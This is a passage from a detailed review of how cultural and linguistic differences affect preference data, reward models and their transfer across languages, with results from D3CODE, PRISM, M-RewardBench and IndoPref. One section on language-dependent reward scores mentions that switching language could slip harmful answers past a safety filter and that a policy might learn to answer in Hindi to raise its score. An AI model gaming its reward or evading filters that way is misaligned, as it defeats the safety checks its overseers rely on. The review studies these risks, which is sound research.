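In most cases, people agreed more with others from their own region, but they agreed little with almost everyone. The researchers deliberately picked half of the comments from those that had divided earlier raters, which lowers all of these figures. They also grouped people by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values. One of the six moral groups was more cohesive than any region, with agreement of 0.18, and another was less cohesive than any region, at 0.07.

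Regions disagreed most about comments that mention religion, gender identity or sexual orientation. For one comment complaining about transgender athletes, most raters in the Arab, Latin American, North American and Oceanian samples called it offensive, while most in the other four did not. With as few as three raters per region, one person can flip a regional majority, so the pattern across hundreds of comments is more reliable than individual examples like this.

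### How much of the variation is national?

Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed eight datasets of this kind, including PRISM, DICES and D3CODE. They had searched 1,062 candidate records, and only these eight reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. For ratings on a numerical scale, their starting model was

rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + noise.

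They then added each rater's cultural zone, one of the groups of countries on Inglehart and Welzel's map, and checked how much of the variation in strictness it explained. Zone improved the model's fit in six of the eight datasets, but it reduced the variance between raters by only about 5% on average. Age, gender and ethnicity together did about as well. Zone also improved predictions in six datasets when the model already included those demographics, so it explains some variation that they don't.

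On these figures, about 95% of the variation in strictness is between people from the same zone. Culture can still matter, because average strictness can miss disagreements that cancel out. If raters in one zone are harsher about blasphemy and milder about insults to politicians, their overall strictness may match everyone else's. Saakyan and colleagues also looked at individual items and found that roughly 10% were culturally sensitive. Labelling that ignored culture would probably mark these items as safe, even though people in some part of the cultural map consider them unsafe.

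Variation between countries and variation within them have different consequences for a developer. Suppose 60% of users in one country and 40% in another, with equally many users in each, want a condolence message that mentions faith. One message for both countries suits 50% of users. A separate message for each country suits 60%, and the other 40% still get a message they don't want. Adapting to the individual would suit nearly everyone. If the figure were 50% in both countries, national models would not help, and data from either country would predict the other's average as well as its own.

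Small differences between countries therefore make it more reasonable to reuse a dataset from another country, at least for everyday requests. But because people within a country differ widely, hiring local annotators may not be enough to capture local preferences. If a firm hires 50 Brazilians through an English-language crowdwork site, they may resemble its American annotators in age, education and outlook more than they resemble most Brazilians. Newer projects have begun to separate groups within a country. The safety benchmark *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) splits its Indian raters into Tamil, Hindi and Indian English groups, though with only four people in each.

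### Evidence that groups agree

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence of stability. The researchers turned items from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action. In one, a manager frightened of layoffs asks whether to admit this fear to the team. For each request, ten people from a pool of 550 said which action was preferable, giving about 23,000 judgements. The researchers compared how often different groups chose the action that expressed a given trait.

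| Trait | England | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 46% |
| Emotion regulation | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 41% | 43% |

The figures for men and women were within two points of each other on every trait. Age made slightly more difference. People under 35 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% for older groups.

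This is decent evidence that English and American raters give similar advice on average. It is weak evidence about the rest of the world, because only about 7% of the ratings came from people from other countries. The averages could also hide disagreement. If the English favour empathy towards a colleague and toughness towards a landlord, and Americans the reverse, both groups could have the same overall rate. Comparing the groups scenario by scenario would be a stronger test, but ten raters each is too few to do it reliably.

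The difference in subject matter probably explains much of the contrast with D3CODE. People in every society disagree about whether to confront a gossiping colleague, whereas comments about religion and sexuality involve norms that vary more between societies. Using preference comparisons collected in other countries is less risky for a developer building a tool for workplace emails than for one building a content filter.

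### Can a survey measure a model's culture?

Other researchers put survey questions to language models instead of people and report which country's answers the models' answers most resemble. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that these results are unreliable. They identify three assumptions behind the method: that a model's cultural leaning stays the same when the question format changes, that its leaning on a few issues predicts its leaning on others, and that a prompt can make it adopt a given culture's views.

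To test the first assumption, they gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They changed only the order of the answer options and whether the model replied with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the changes in format often moved the models' answers by more than that. A model's answers could therefore seem to shift from one country's views to another's because "very important" was listed last instead of first.

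The evidence didn't support the other two assumptions either. When Khan and colleagues grouped models and countries using only some cultural dimensions, the groupings were close to random and depended heavily on which dimensions they included. Even carefully optimised prompts produced erratic answers that didn't resemble those of any human population.

A related problem is that the values a model reports are a poor guide to the advice it gives. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested 25 models, all of which rated themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale. Yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in situations where people were divided.

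This criticism doesn't affect DICES or D3CODE, whose ratings came from people. It does limit what anyone can conclude about the models in the Community Alignment study. The Meta researchers, who cite Khan and colleagues, avoided multiple-choice questions. They let each model answer the 60 prompts freely, then had GPT-4o judge which way the answer leaned compared with the balanced one. That removes the problem with answer options, but the models' leanings still varied by language. Models that gave secular-rational and self-expression answers in English did so somewhat less in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. The results are best read as describing what models write by default in a given language. That default is what matters for a preference dataset, because annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown.

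### When the answers are too alike

The Meta researchers collected 20 answers to each survey prompt from each of 21 models. In English, nearly every model scored in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. They report that the models' answers matched only 41% of human preference scores, which is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model on both dimensions.

The 41% also shares the weakness of the human scores. If the lowest model scores were at the midpoint, a population choosing at random, with three choices per dimension, would produce a match of about 40%. Leaving out the default answers also removed many choices that agreed with the models, since those answers mostly leaned towards self-expression. Putting them back shifts the human scores towards self-expression but leaves them balanced between traditional and secular-rational. The 41% is therefore a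 rough figure, but the narrow range of the models' answers doesn't depend on it.

That narrow range shows up directly in the sets of answers an annotator might see. Preference datasets usually offer at most four, each drawn independently from one or more models. Averaged across the 21 models, a set of four contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer only 30% of the time. If a model writes a traditional answer with probability p, the chance that four independent draws include one is

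1 − (1 − p)⁴.

If p is the same for every prompt, a result of 15% corresponds to a p of about 4%, and it would take 23 draws to reach a 60% chance of including one. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, varied the wording more than the values and did not reliably help.

Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, and a religious annotator in Brazil would like an answer that mentions faith. If all four answers on offer recommend time, rest and talking to friends, the annotator picks the warmest or the shortest. That choice gives a reward model information about warmth or length but none about faith, and hiring more religious annotators wouldn't change that.

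Mixing models doesn't help much either. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families and measured how often the models recommended the same action. Even where people split evenly, the models' agreement never fell below 83%. The researchers had told the models to choose one action, which ruled out presenting both sides, but models from rival companies still mostly chose the same one.

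### Four alignment methods on the same prompts

To test whether this sameness affects training, the Meta researchers used PRISM's opening prompts to build three datasets that differed in how the answers were produced. The first used four independent draws from Llama-3.3-70B. The second used PRISM's original answers from 21 models. For the third, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. On the 60 survey prompts, it raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

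GPT-4o then stood in for an annotator who always prefers one end of one dimension. The researchers used its choices to steer two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in four ways: showing the model ten examples in its prompt, training it to imitate the chosen answers, training it with DPO, and training it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a prompt against one another. GPT-4o also compared each steered model with its original. A win rate of 50% means the steered model did no better than the original. The win rates for DPO, with the smaller model first, were as follows.

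| Preferred value | One model, independent draws | 21 models, original PRISM answers | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49%, 50% | 56%, 53% | 81%, 82% |
| Survival | 51%, 58% | 62%, 60% | 81%, 85% |
| Secular-rational | 53%, 51% | 53%, 52% | 70%, 64% |
| Self-expression | 68%, 59% | 63%, 62% | 96%, 87% |

When the candidate answers were drawn independently, training on the choices of an annotator who always picked the most traditional answer had no effect on the model. Drawing the answers from PRISM's 21 models helped a little. Asking a single model for varied answers helped far more, and the gains extended to the secular-rational and self-expression values that models already favour. Choosing among four secular answers doesn't teach a model to be more secular, because the set has no contrasting answer.

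The DPO results are the cleanest of the four because the researchers kept the penalty for leaving the starting model the same in all but one setting. For GRPO, they tuned the penalty for each run to stop the models collapsing, and it was much weaker in several of the runs on negatively correlated answers. Part of GRPO's improvement may therefore come from the weaker penalty. The researchers describe the gains as covering every method and value, but their results include an exception. When they steered the smaller model towards survival values by showing it examples, the new answers gave a win rate of 43%, compared with 49% for PRISM's original answers.

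GPT-4o, which both labelled the data and scored the results, was also a far more consistent annotator than any person. It matched the researchers' hand labels 86% of the time on the first dimension and 78% on the second. The experiment shows convincingly that varied answers make these values learnable, but not how many real annotators would be needed to learn them from choices that also depend on accuracy, tone and length.

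Negatively correlated sampling also has limits. About 40% of the sets still had no traditional answer, and 47% had no survival-oriented one. The same model also writes every answer, so a devout annotator chooses among Llama's versions of a devout answer, which may not match how the devout people they know talk.

The Meta researchers used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how far people disagree about the same answers. They can't do this with PRISM, which has one annotator per prompt. The annotators are less varied than you would expect from five countries. The final pool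 missed the researchers' demographic targets by a wide margin, although they also released a balanced subset of 2,215 people. Because the instructions were in English, the company that hired the annotators screened them for some knowledge of English, including those who worked in Hindi or Portuguese.

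## Does a reward model work in languages it was not trained on?

Usually it does, if its base model was pretrained on plenty of text in both the language of the preference data and the new one. A reward model trained on English preference data can often pick the better of two Spanish or Turkish answers about as well as one trained on Spanish or Turkish data. There is much less evidence on whether Spanish or Turkish speakers would make the same choices as the English-speaking annotators, because most of the tests are translated from English.

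### The first systematic test

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models in one language and used them to steer policies that wrote in another. For summarisation, they used mT5-XL, a multilingual model, as the base and trained the reward models on human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Each rating marked a single summary as good or bad instead of comparing two summaries. For dialogue, they used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the base and trained the reward models on English, Spanish and Russian comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-rated chats.

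Each starting policy had learned from example answers in its own language but not from preferences. The researchers steered it with either best-of-n, using 64 answers, or reinforcement learning. Judges then compared the new answers with the starting policy's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The judges were two large language models, GPT-4 and PaLM-2-L, joined for English and Spanish by people who described themselves as native or advanced speakers. The two models agreed with these people 59–69% of the time, roughly as often as people agree with one another on such tasks.

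The human judges preferred the new summaries at the following rates.

| Language of the reward model | English, best-of-n | English, reinforcement learning | Spanish, best-of-n | Spanish, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| English | 61% | 61% | 67% | 66% |
| Spanish | 63% | 59% | 69% | 63% |
| Russian | 52% | 62% | 63% | 61% |
| Turkish | 62% | 63% | 66% | 65% |
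| Vietnamese | 52% | 66% | 61% | 65% |

The improvement is statistically significant in 18 of the 20 cases where the reward model was trained on a different language. The exceptions are the Russian and Vietnamese reward models when used for best-of-n in English.

The table is much weaker evidence that a foreign reward model can beat a native one. People judged 100 pairs of summaries per combination for best-of-n and 250 for reinforcement learning, so the margins of error are about 10 and 6 points. The Vietnamese reward model's five-point lead over the English one on English summaries could easily be due to chance. In dialogue, the foreign reward model did slightly better than the native one on English answers (71% for the Spanish model against 68% for the English) but slightly worse on Spanish answers (52% for the English model against 56% for the Spanish).

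### Can a foreign reward model beat a native one?

The language-model judges gave far more verdicts. When PaLM-2-L judged the best-of-n outputs, the English reward model beat the native one in all five other summarisation languages, by an average of 5.4 points.

Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because a policy can't easily exploit another language's quirks. If the Spanish ratings happen to favour summaries containing "según" ("according to"), a Spanish reward model would learn to score those summaries higher, and a Spanish policy trained with it would start using "según" everywhere. An English reward model may similarly favour "according to", but a Spanish policy wouldn't raise its score this way because it doesn't write those words.

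To test this, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the variation when a reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and reported without a margin of error. Both figures are high, and word counts predict the scores nearly as well when the language changes.

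A second piece of evidence is a translation experiment. The researchers translated the source ratings into the target language, trained new reward models on the translations, and compared them with the foreign reward models, which were trained on the untranslated ratings. Across the 30 pairs of different languages, the foreign reward models had an average win rate of 58.8%, and those trained on translations 57.5%. This fits the explanation, since a reward model trained on translated text can pick up quirks of the target language. But the researchers acknowledge that translation errors could also account for the 1.3-point gap.

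The full set of results suggests that foreign reward models are about equal to native ones. The six native reward models in the same experiment averaged 58.7%, almost the same as the foreign ones. For the five languages other than English, foreign reward models from languages other than English averaged 59.6%, against 59.3% for native ones. The advantage in this experiment came from the English reward model, which was trained on 14,031 ratings, while each of the others had between 7,679 and 8,741. More data can't be the whole explanation, because with reinforcement learning, English gained most from the Vietnamese reward model, which had one of the smallest training sets.

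Some of what carries over may not require understanding the language, because a preference for longer answers can be applied in any language. In the dialogue data, a rule of always picking the longer answer matched 68.1% of the recorded Spanish choices, and the English reward model matched 68.4%. The dialogue reward models agreed with the length rule only 73% of the time, so they had also learned other things.

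Developers who lack preference data in a language may also lack example answers in it, and the lack of examples seems to be the bigger problem. With an English reward model and best-of-n, Turkish summaries had a win rate of 67% when the policy was trained on Turkish examples, but only 47% when it was trained on English examples translated into Turkish. Translating the Turkish examples into English and back gave 62%, so most of the loss seems to come from differences between the two sets of examples, which mix news and how-to articles in different proportions, rather than translation errors.

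### English data against its own translations

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, found a clearer advantage for English. They took 86,000 comparisons from five English datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained reward models on each version, starting from two small multilingual models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and tested them on translations of the English benchmark RewardBench. They report that the English reward models beat the target-language ones by 3–4% on average. The advantage ranged from 2.6 points for Spanish with Qwen to 6.0 for Italian with Llama.

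The "Korean" reward model learned the English datasets' verdicts from a machine translation, and the test also used translated English verdicts, so the result doesn't show that English speakers' preferences predict Korean choices better than Korean speakers' preferences do. The experiment compares the same choices in their original wording and in machine translation. The English version's largest gains were in reasoning, which includes a lot of code and mathematics, where a small translation error can spoil an example. In Chinese, it gained 27 points on reasoning with Llama and 17 with Qwen, but in chat it did worse than the reward model trained on the translations, by 14 points with Llama and 11 with Qwen.

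Hong and colleagues attribute the English advantage to the base model's internal representations, the lists of numbers (vectors) it converts text into. They ran the same passage through each reward model in five languages, which gave one vector per language. To measure how similar the vectors were, they combined them into a matrix and divided its largest singular value by the sum of its five singular values. The result is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction, and 0.2 if they are equally long and at right angles.

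The English reward models stayed closest to the model they started from, while the Korean ones moved furthest towards 1. One explanation is that a multilingual base model already represents many languages well, and training on English disturbs those representations least. Consistent with this, the Llama reward models lost more of the distinctions between languages than the Qwen ones and gained more from using English. But noisy translations might also explain the results, by both damaging the representations and lowering accuracy. Training on comparisons written and judged by Korean speakers would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

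The English reward model's advantage also held when the reward models were used to train policies. The researchers had a larger Qwen model write four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst answers to each, and trained the Qwen model on those pairs with DPO. A language model again judged the results, and the English reward model produced better policies than the target-language reward models in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and tied in Chinese.

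### How much accuracy falls outside English

Even if an English reward model is the best one available for Korean, it may still judge Korean answers less accurately than English ones. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in 23 languages. They translated RewardBench's prompts and answers with Google Translate, and people then checked the translations and removed items that depended on English, such as requests for rhymes. This left about 2,900 items per language, each with one answer marked as better. The researchers added a separate set of questions about translation quality in German and Chinese.

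The size of the drop depended on the type of reward model. General chat models prompted to act as judges lost 3 points on average compared with English. Reward models that output a score directly lost more than 8, as did models trained with DPO, whose answer probabilities can serve as scores. The worst models of these two kinds lost more than 13 points. Among the ten best models overall, accuracy fell by about 6 points in ordinary chat, hard chat and safety, but by only 2 in reasoning. Losses in chat varied widely between models, with GPT-4 Turbo losing 1.6 points and URM, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, losing 20.8.

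Average accuracy across all the models also varied by language, from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French, while URM's ranged from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish. Models generally did better in languages with more text available for training.

Part of the drop comes from the translation. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker system, accuracy fell by another 1–3 points. They expected good human translations to give results similar to Google's, but did not test this.

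The drop has since become much smaller. GPT-4 Turbo led the original ranking with an average of 83.5% across the 23 languages, and URM, the best model that outputs a score directly, averaged 76.2%. *CroCo* (2026) reports 90.8% for the general model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 88.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model trained on English preferences.

Training in many languages helps a little more. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, using 100,000 examples in 72 languages. The examples included human preferences, exam questions, mathematics, code and safety judgements. They compared these models with others on RewardBench, M-RewardBench and IndoPref, a test that Indonesian speakers wrote and judged.

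| Model | Languages in its reward training | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench (translated) | IndoPref (Indonesian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 89.7% | 88.5% | 73.2% |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | English | 91.0% | 88.1% | 72.7% |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 72 languages | 90.8% | 89.2% | 74.1% |
| Nemotron-49B | English | 88.7% | 88.3% | 69.6% |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 13 languages | 89.6% | 89.0% | 68.4% |

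Qwen3-14B, which had no special training as a judge, did nearly as well in translation as in English, so most of the ability to work across languages seems to come from the base model. Multilingual training added about one point on the translated test compared with English-only training. On the Indonesian test, multilingual training helped the Qwen model slightly, but the multilingual Nemotron did slightly worse than the English one.

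English also remained the best language for instructions and reasoning. When the smallest untrained model, Qwen3-4B, had to read its instructions and reason in the language of the answers, its accuracy on M-RewardBench fell from 84.6% to 75.9%, while the mR3 version's accuracy fell only from 87.6% to about 85.6%.

These results may not apply to languages with little written text online, because every language in M-RewardBench has at least a moderate amount of training data. Anugraha and colleagues tested some languages with less, but mainly on questions with a right answer. Their largest model checked solutions to mathematics problems with 95% accuracy in high-resource languages and 89% in low-resource ones. These figures are little evidence of how well it can judge which of two condolence messages people would prefer.

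### The same answer gets different scores

A reward model can rank answers well in every language and still give the same content higher scores in some languages than in others. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 points to both answers in a Hindi pair doesn't change it. Training on such pairs therefore doesn't force scores in different languages onto a common scale, and accuracy on them doesn't reveal a mismatch. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four prompted judges the same content in 23 languages. Languages with less text online tended to receive higher scores. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top, and English, French and Italian were near the bottom.

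Differences in scores between languages matter when a developer uses one cut-off for all languages, for instance to filter out unsafe answers. With the cut-off at the median score, the share of answers that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points in one set of comparisons. One Skywork reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly in the safety test, but 23% of the English answers passed the cut-off, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Someone could also get more harmful answers past the filter by switching language. Reinforcement learning might similarly train a policy that can choose its language to answer in Hindi, because doing so could raise its score.

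The problem may be small among closely related languages. In *CroCo*, an English-trained reward model scored one policy's answers in seven European languages. Its average scores differed by at most about 0.9 points between languages, compared with a standard deviation of about 6 within each language. The answers themselves differed between languages, so this comparison is less exact than Zhou's. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators tended to give higher scores to text that was harder for their base models to predict, but this did not explain all of the difference between languages.

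### Translated tests keep the original verdicts

Suppose an English dataset contains two notes declining a wedding invitation, and the annotators preferred the franker one. A benchmark developer translates both notes into Korean and keeps the franker one marked as correct. If most Korean readers would find that note rude, a reward model that can read Korean gets the item right by applying the taste it learned from the English annotators, and wrong by agreeing with the Korean readers.

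High accuracy on a translated benchmark therefore shows that a reward model can recognise the source annotators' preferences in another language, but not that speakers of that language share them. Of the three shifts, the benchmark tests only those in prompts and answers, while preferences are assumed to stay the same.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of items on which target speakers agree with the source verdicts, and b the reward model's accuracy on the translated benchmark. If the reward model's errors are unrelated to the disagreements, it matches the target speakers' choices with probability

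ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

With a = 80% and b = 90%, this is 74%. Raising b to 100% would increase it only to 80%. A reward model that matched the target speakers perfectly would score 80% on the benchmark and look worse than the borrowed one.

The checks behind M-RewardBench give a rough idea of how often speakers of other languages agree with English verdicts, though the results mix real disagreement with mistakes. Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to choose between translated answers for a sample of items. At first, the speakers agreed with the English verdicts 80.0% of the time in Spanish, 84.1% in Hindi and 86.7% in Indonesian. After the researchers filtered and corrected the data, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. They attributed most of the disagreements to annotation errors, such as preferring a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal in the safety section. After discussing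 these cases with the annotators, they updated the labels to fit what that section was meant to test.

That is a reasonable way to build a test of whether reward models favour refusals, but it also removes evidence that native speakers might want something different. One of the disputed Indonesian items asks how to use valerian or kava for anxiety. One answer refuses to explain how to prepare a herbal tea, and the other offers general guidance. People could reasonably disagree about which is better, and the balance of opinion may vary between countries. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that they saw preferences reverse between languages and that their benchmark doesn't explicitly test cultural preferences.

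Reward models may also undervalue natural writing if they inherit language models' preference for machine-translated wording. In *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026), language models mostly preferred machine-translated Swedish sentences to human translations, even when the machine's wording was obviously awkward. A benchmark made entirely of translated answers would not reveal this tendency in a reward model, because it contains no comparisons between natural and awkward answers.

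The experiments by Wu and colleagues are better evidence, because Spanish speakers judged Spanish summaries directly. Their method still assumes that a good English answer remains good when translated into Spanish. They consider this a modest assumption for most tasks, but expect reward models to transfer less well where culture affects what counts as a good answer. Summarisation is a favourable case, since the judges were told to look for coherence, accuracy and coverage, which readers in most countries probably want.

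### A test written in Indonesian

*IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences in Indonesian instead of using translated ones. Fluent Indonesian speakers prepared 522 prompts, writing many from scratch and adapting others from local or educational material. Five language models answered each prompt, and two groups of native speakers rated the answers for relevance and fluency and picked a favourite. This produced 4,099 comparisons. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted 74.3% of them correctly, and a Skywork reward model predicted 71.7%.

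These figures are about 15 points below the results on M-RewardBench, but the gap doesn't measure how far Indonesian preferences differ from English ones. RewardBench consists of checked pairs in which one answer is definitely better, while IndoPref compares answers from five capable models, and some of those answers are probably close in quality. InstructGPT's reward models were no more accurate at predicting their own labellers' preferences, so 74% is not unusually low.

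The results by category also don't suggest a cultural gap. Gemini predicted about 82% of choices in creative writing and 83% in open questions, where taste and local customs should matter most. It did worst on translation, at 58%, and got only 69% on coding. Some of the difficulty may come from the judge models' language ability. When Wiyono and colleagues translated the judging instructions into Indonesian, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 63.5%, although Gemini's barely changed.

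The annotators were few and came from a narrow range of backgrounds, so they may not represent the more than 200 million speakers of Indonesian. The candidate responses may also have been too similar to reveal differences in values, as were the sets of answers Meta's researchers studied. A more direct test would have Indonesian and English speakers judge the same answers, each in their own language, and include subjects such as religion and family, where their preferences are more likely to differ.

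## Whose opinions, cultures and dialects do reused reward models favour?

One well-known reward model ranks countries much as Americans do. Many reward models give lower scores to African American Language than to standard English, at least in machine-generated tests, and leading ones favour some gender stereotypes. It is less certain how much of this affects what people read, because a language model doesn't always learn the biases of the reward model used to train it.

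Researchers usually test a reward model by having it score answers they wrote themselves. They change one thing, such as the name of a country, and see how the score changes. This is easier than surveying a chatbot, which may refuse to answer or change the subject. But it only shows how the reward model scores those particular answers, and a policy may never write either of them.

### Opinions about countries, and opinions from them

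Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested the 2023 Starling reward model with questions about countries. They collected the questions from AskReddit, a discussion forum, and kept 554 after removing duplicates and questions with a factual answer. Examples include which country has the best flag and which country people never want to visit. ChatGPT wrote a template answer to each question, such as "{country} has the best flag, in my opinion", and the researchers filled in the names of 181 countries. For every question they ranked the countries by the reward model's scores, reversing the order if the question was about something bad. They then averaged each country's ranks across the questions.

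Gallup had asked Americans for their opinion of about 20 of these countries, and Starling's ranking closely matched the polls. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.93 with Gallup's 2017 results and 0.85 with its 2023 results. Among the countries in both polls, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan came top and North Korea came last. Across all 181 countries, only Morocco ranked above the United States.

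This doesn't show that Starling learned its ranking from Americans. GPT-4, not people, made the choices in Starling's training data. Some of the leaning may also come from the base model, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests. People in many countries would probably put Canada above North Korea, so polls from Britain or Japan might also have correlated highly with the ranking. The ranking is also less consistent than the correlations suggest. The United Kingdom's average rank was 68, and a country ranked at random would average 91, so its position must have varied a lot from question to question.

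Ryan and colleagues also tested whose opinions chat models' answers match most closely, using 245 survey questions that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each answer option with the share of people in each country who had picked it. Before chat training, Llama 2 matched Nigerian answers 2.5 points better than American ones, but the chat version matched American answers 3.5 points better than Nigerian ones. The American lead over Jordan grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points and the lead over China from 1.4 to 3.1, while the comparison with Germany and Australia hardly changed.

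The other models they tested, all from 2023, showed similar trends. But the shifts are small and were measured with multiple-choice questions. Khan and colleagues found that reordering the options in such questions can change a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Meta also hasn't released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, so outsiders can't tell whether its preference data or its example answers caused the shift.

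Newer chat models seem to have a related leaning. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares advice from three models, including GPT-5.4, on ten personal dilemmas with World Values Survey results from ten countries. The advice was on average more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, while for Japan the advice was less individualist than the answers. The study examines only finished models, so it doesn't show whether reward models contributed to this leaning.

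### Opinions of social groups

People within a country disagree, so a reward model may agree with some groups more than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models' results on 493 Pew survey questions with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

Elle converted each reward model's scores for the answer options into shares that add up to one:

share of option c = exp(score of c) / sum of exp(score) over all options.

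The alignment between a reward model and a group is then the average over questions of

1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale by which one set of shares has to move to become the other. Suppose a question has four ordered options, the reward model's shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a group's are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The average move is one step out of a possible three, so the alignment is 0.67.

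The level of alignment depended mostly on the reward model. When Elle ran a similar comparison with PRISM participants, alignment ranged from 0.73 for the Beaver model to 0.93 for Pythia 7B. The ranking of groups by alignment varied much less between models. On the Pew questions, the rank correlation between two reward models averaged 0.67 across all groups. It was 0.91 for income brackets and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The reward models were most aligned with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and least aligned with some religious groups and people at the political extremes.

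The levels of alignment mean little, because the scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. If two options score 0.5 points apart, their shares are 62% and 38%. Multiplying every score by ten changes the shares to 99% and 1%. The rescaled reward model would look far less aligned with a public that splits 60 to 40, even though it would pick the same answers in best-of-n and would train the same ideal policy if the developer also multiplied β by ten.

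The scale could also explain part of the stable order. A reward model whose scores barely differ gives every option a nearly equal share, so it will tend to match the groups that are most evenly divided. Several such models would rank the groups alike even if they favoured different options. Adding a hypothetical reward model that gives every option the same score would show how much of the order this explains.

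Elle then tried to steer the scores by describing a group in the prompt. One version added a short biography, another told the reward model to answer as a member of the group, and a third added a survey question about the person's background with its answer. The effects were tiny, and most reward models matched a group better without any description. So a developer can't rely on describing the intended users in the prompt to adapt a borrowed reward model.

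All seven reward models date from 2023, and no one seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. Reward models that reason in writing before giving a verdict might respond better to a description of the user.

Elle found no common pattern of stereotyping across the seven older reward models, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found one in more recent models. They gave each reward model a short context and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. All five leading models they examined in detail favoured the gender stereotype, in 52–67% of pairs. Four also favoured stereotypes about occupations, but for race, four favoured the continuation that contradicted the stereotype. In a wider pool of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the opposite.

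These leanings can cancel out in an average. One Skywork reward model chose the stereotype in 64% of the gender pairs, but in only 51% of all pairs. Results also depend on the test. ArmoRM had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models, but showed almost no bias in a different test that only swapped "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations. A developer who runs a single test on a borrowed reward model could easily conclude that it is neutral.

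### English dialects

People who speak the same language as the annotators can still be poorly served if they speak a different dialect. To measure this, Ryan and colleagues tested chat models on transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. One player describes a secret word without using certain forbidden words. The model reads the conversation up to the point where the other player guesses correctly, and has to name the word.

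Before training as chatbots, the models succeeded only about 5–8% of the time, and the gap between dialects was about 1 point. After training, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. Most of it arose in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. This stage raised one Mistral-based model's accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Another model, OpenChat, gained 36, 28 and 20 points. The gap between American and Indian English therefore grew by 14 points in the first model and 16 in the second. Preference training came afterwards and had a much smaller effect.

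The gap was small at the start partly because a model that fails more than nine games in ten has little room to do worse in one dialect than another. Accuracy also rose in every dialect. Still, reusing someone else's example answers may give a developer's model a larger dialect gap than reusing their comparisons.

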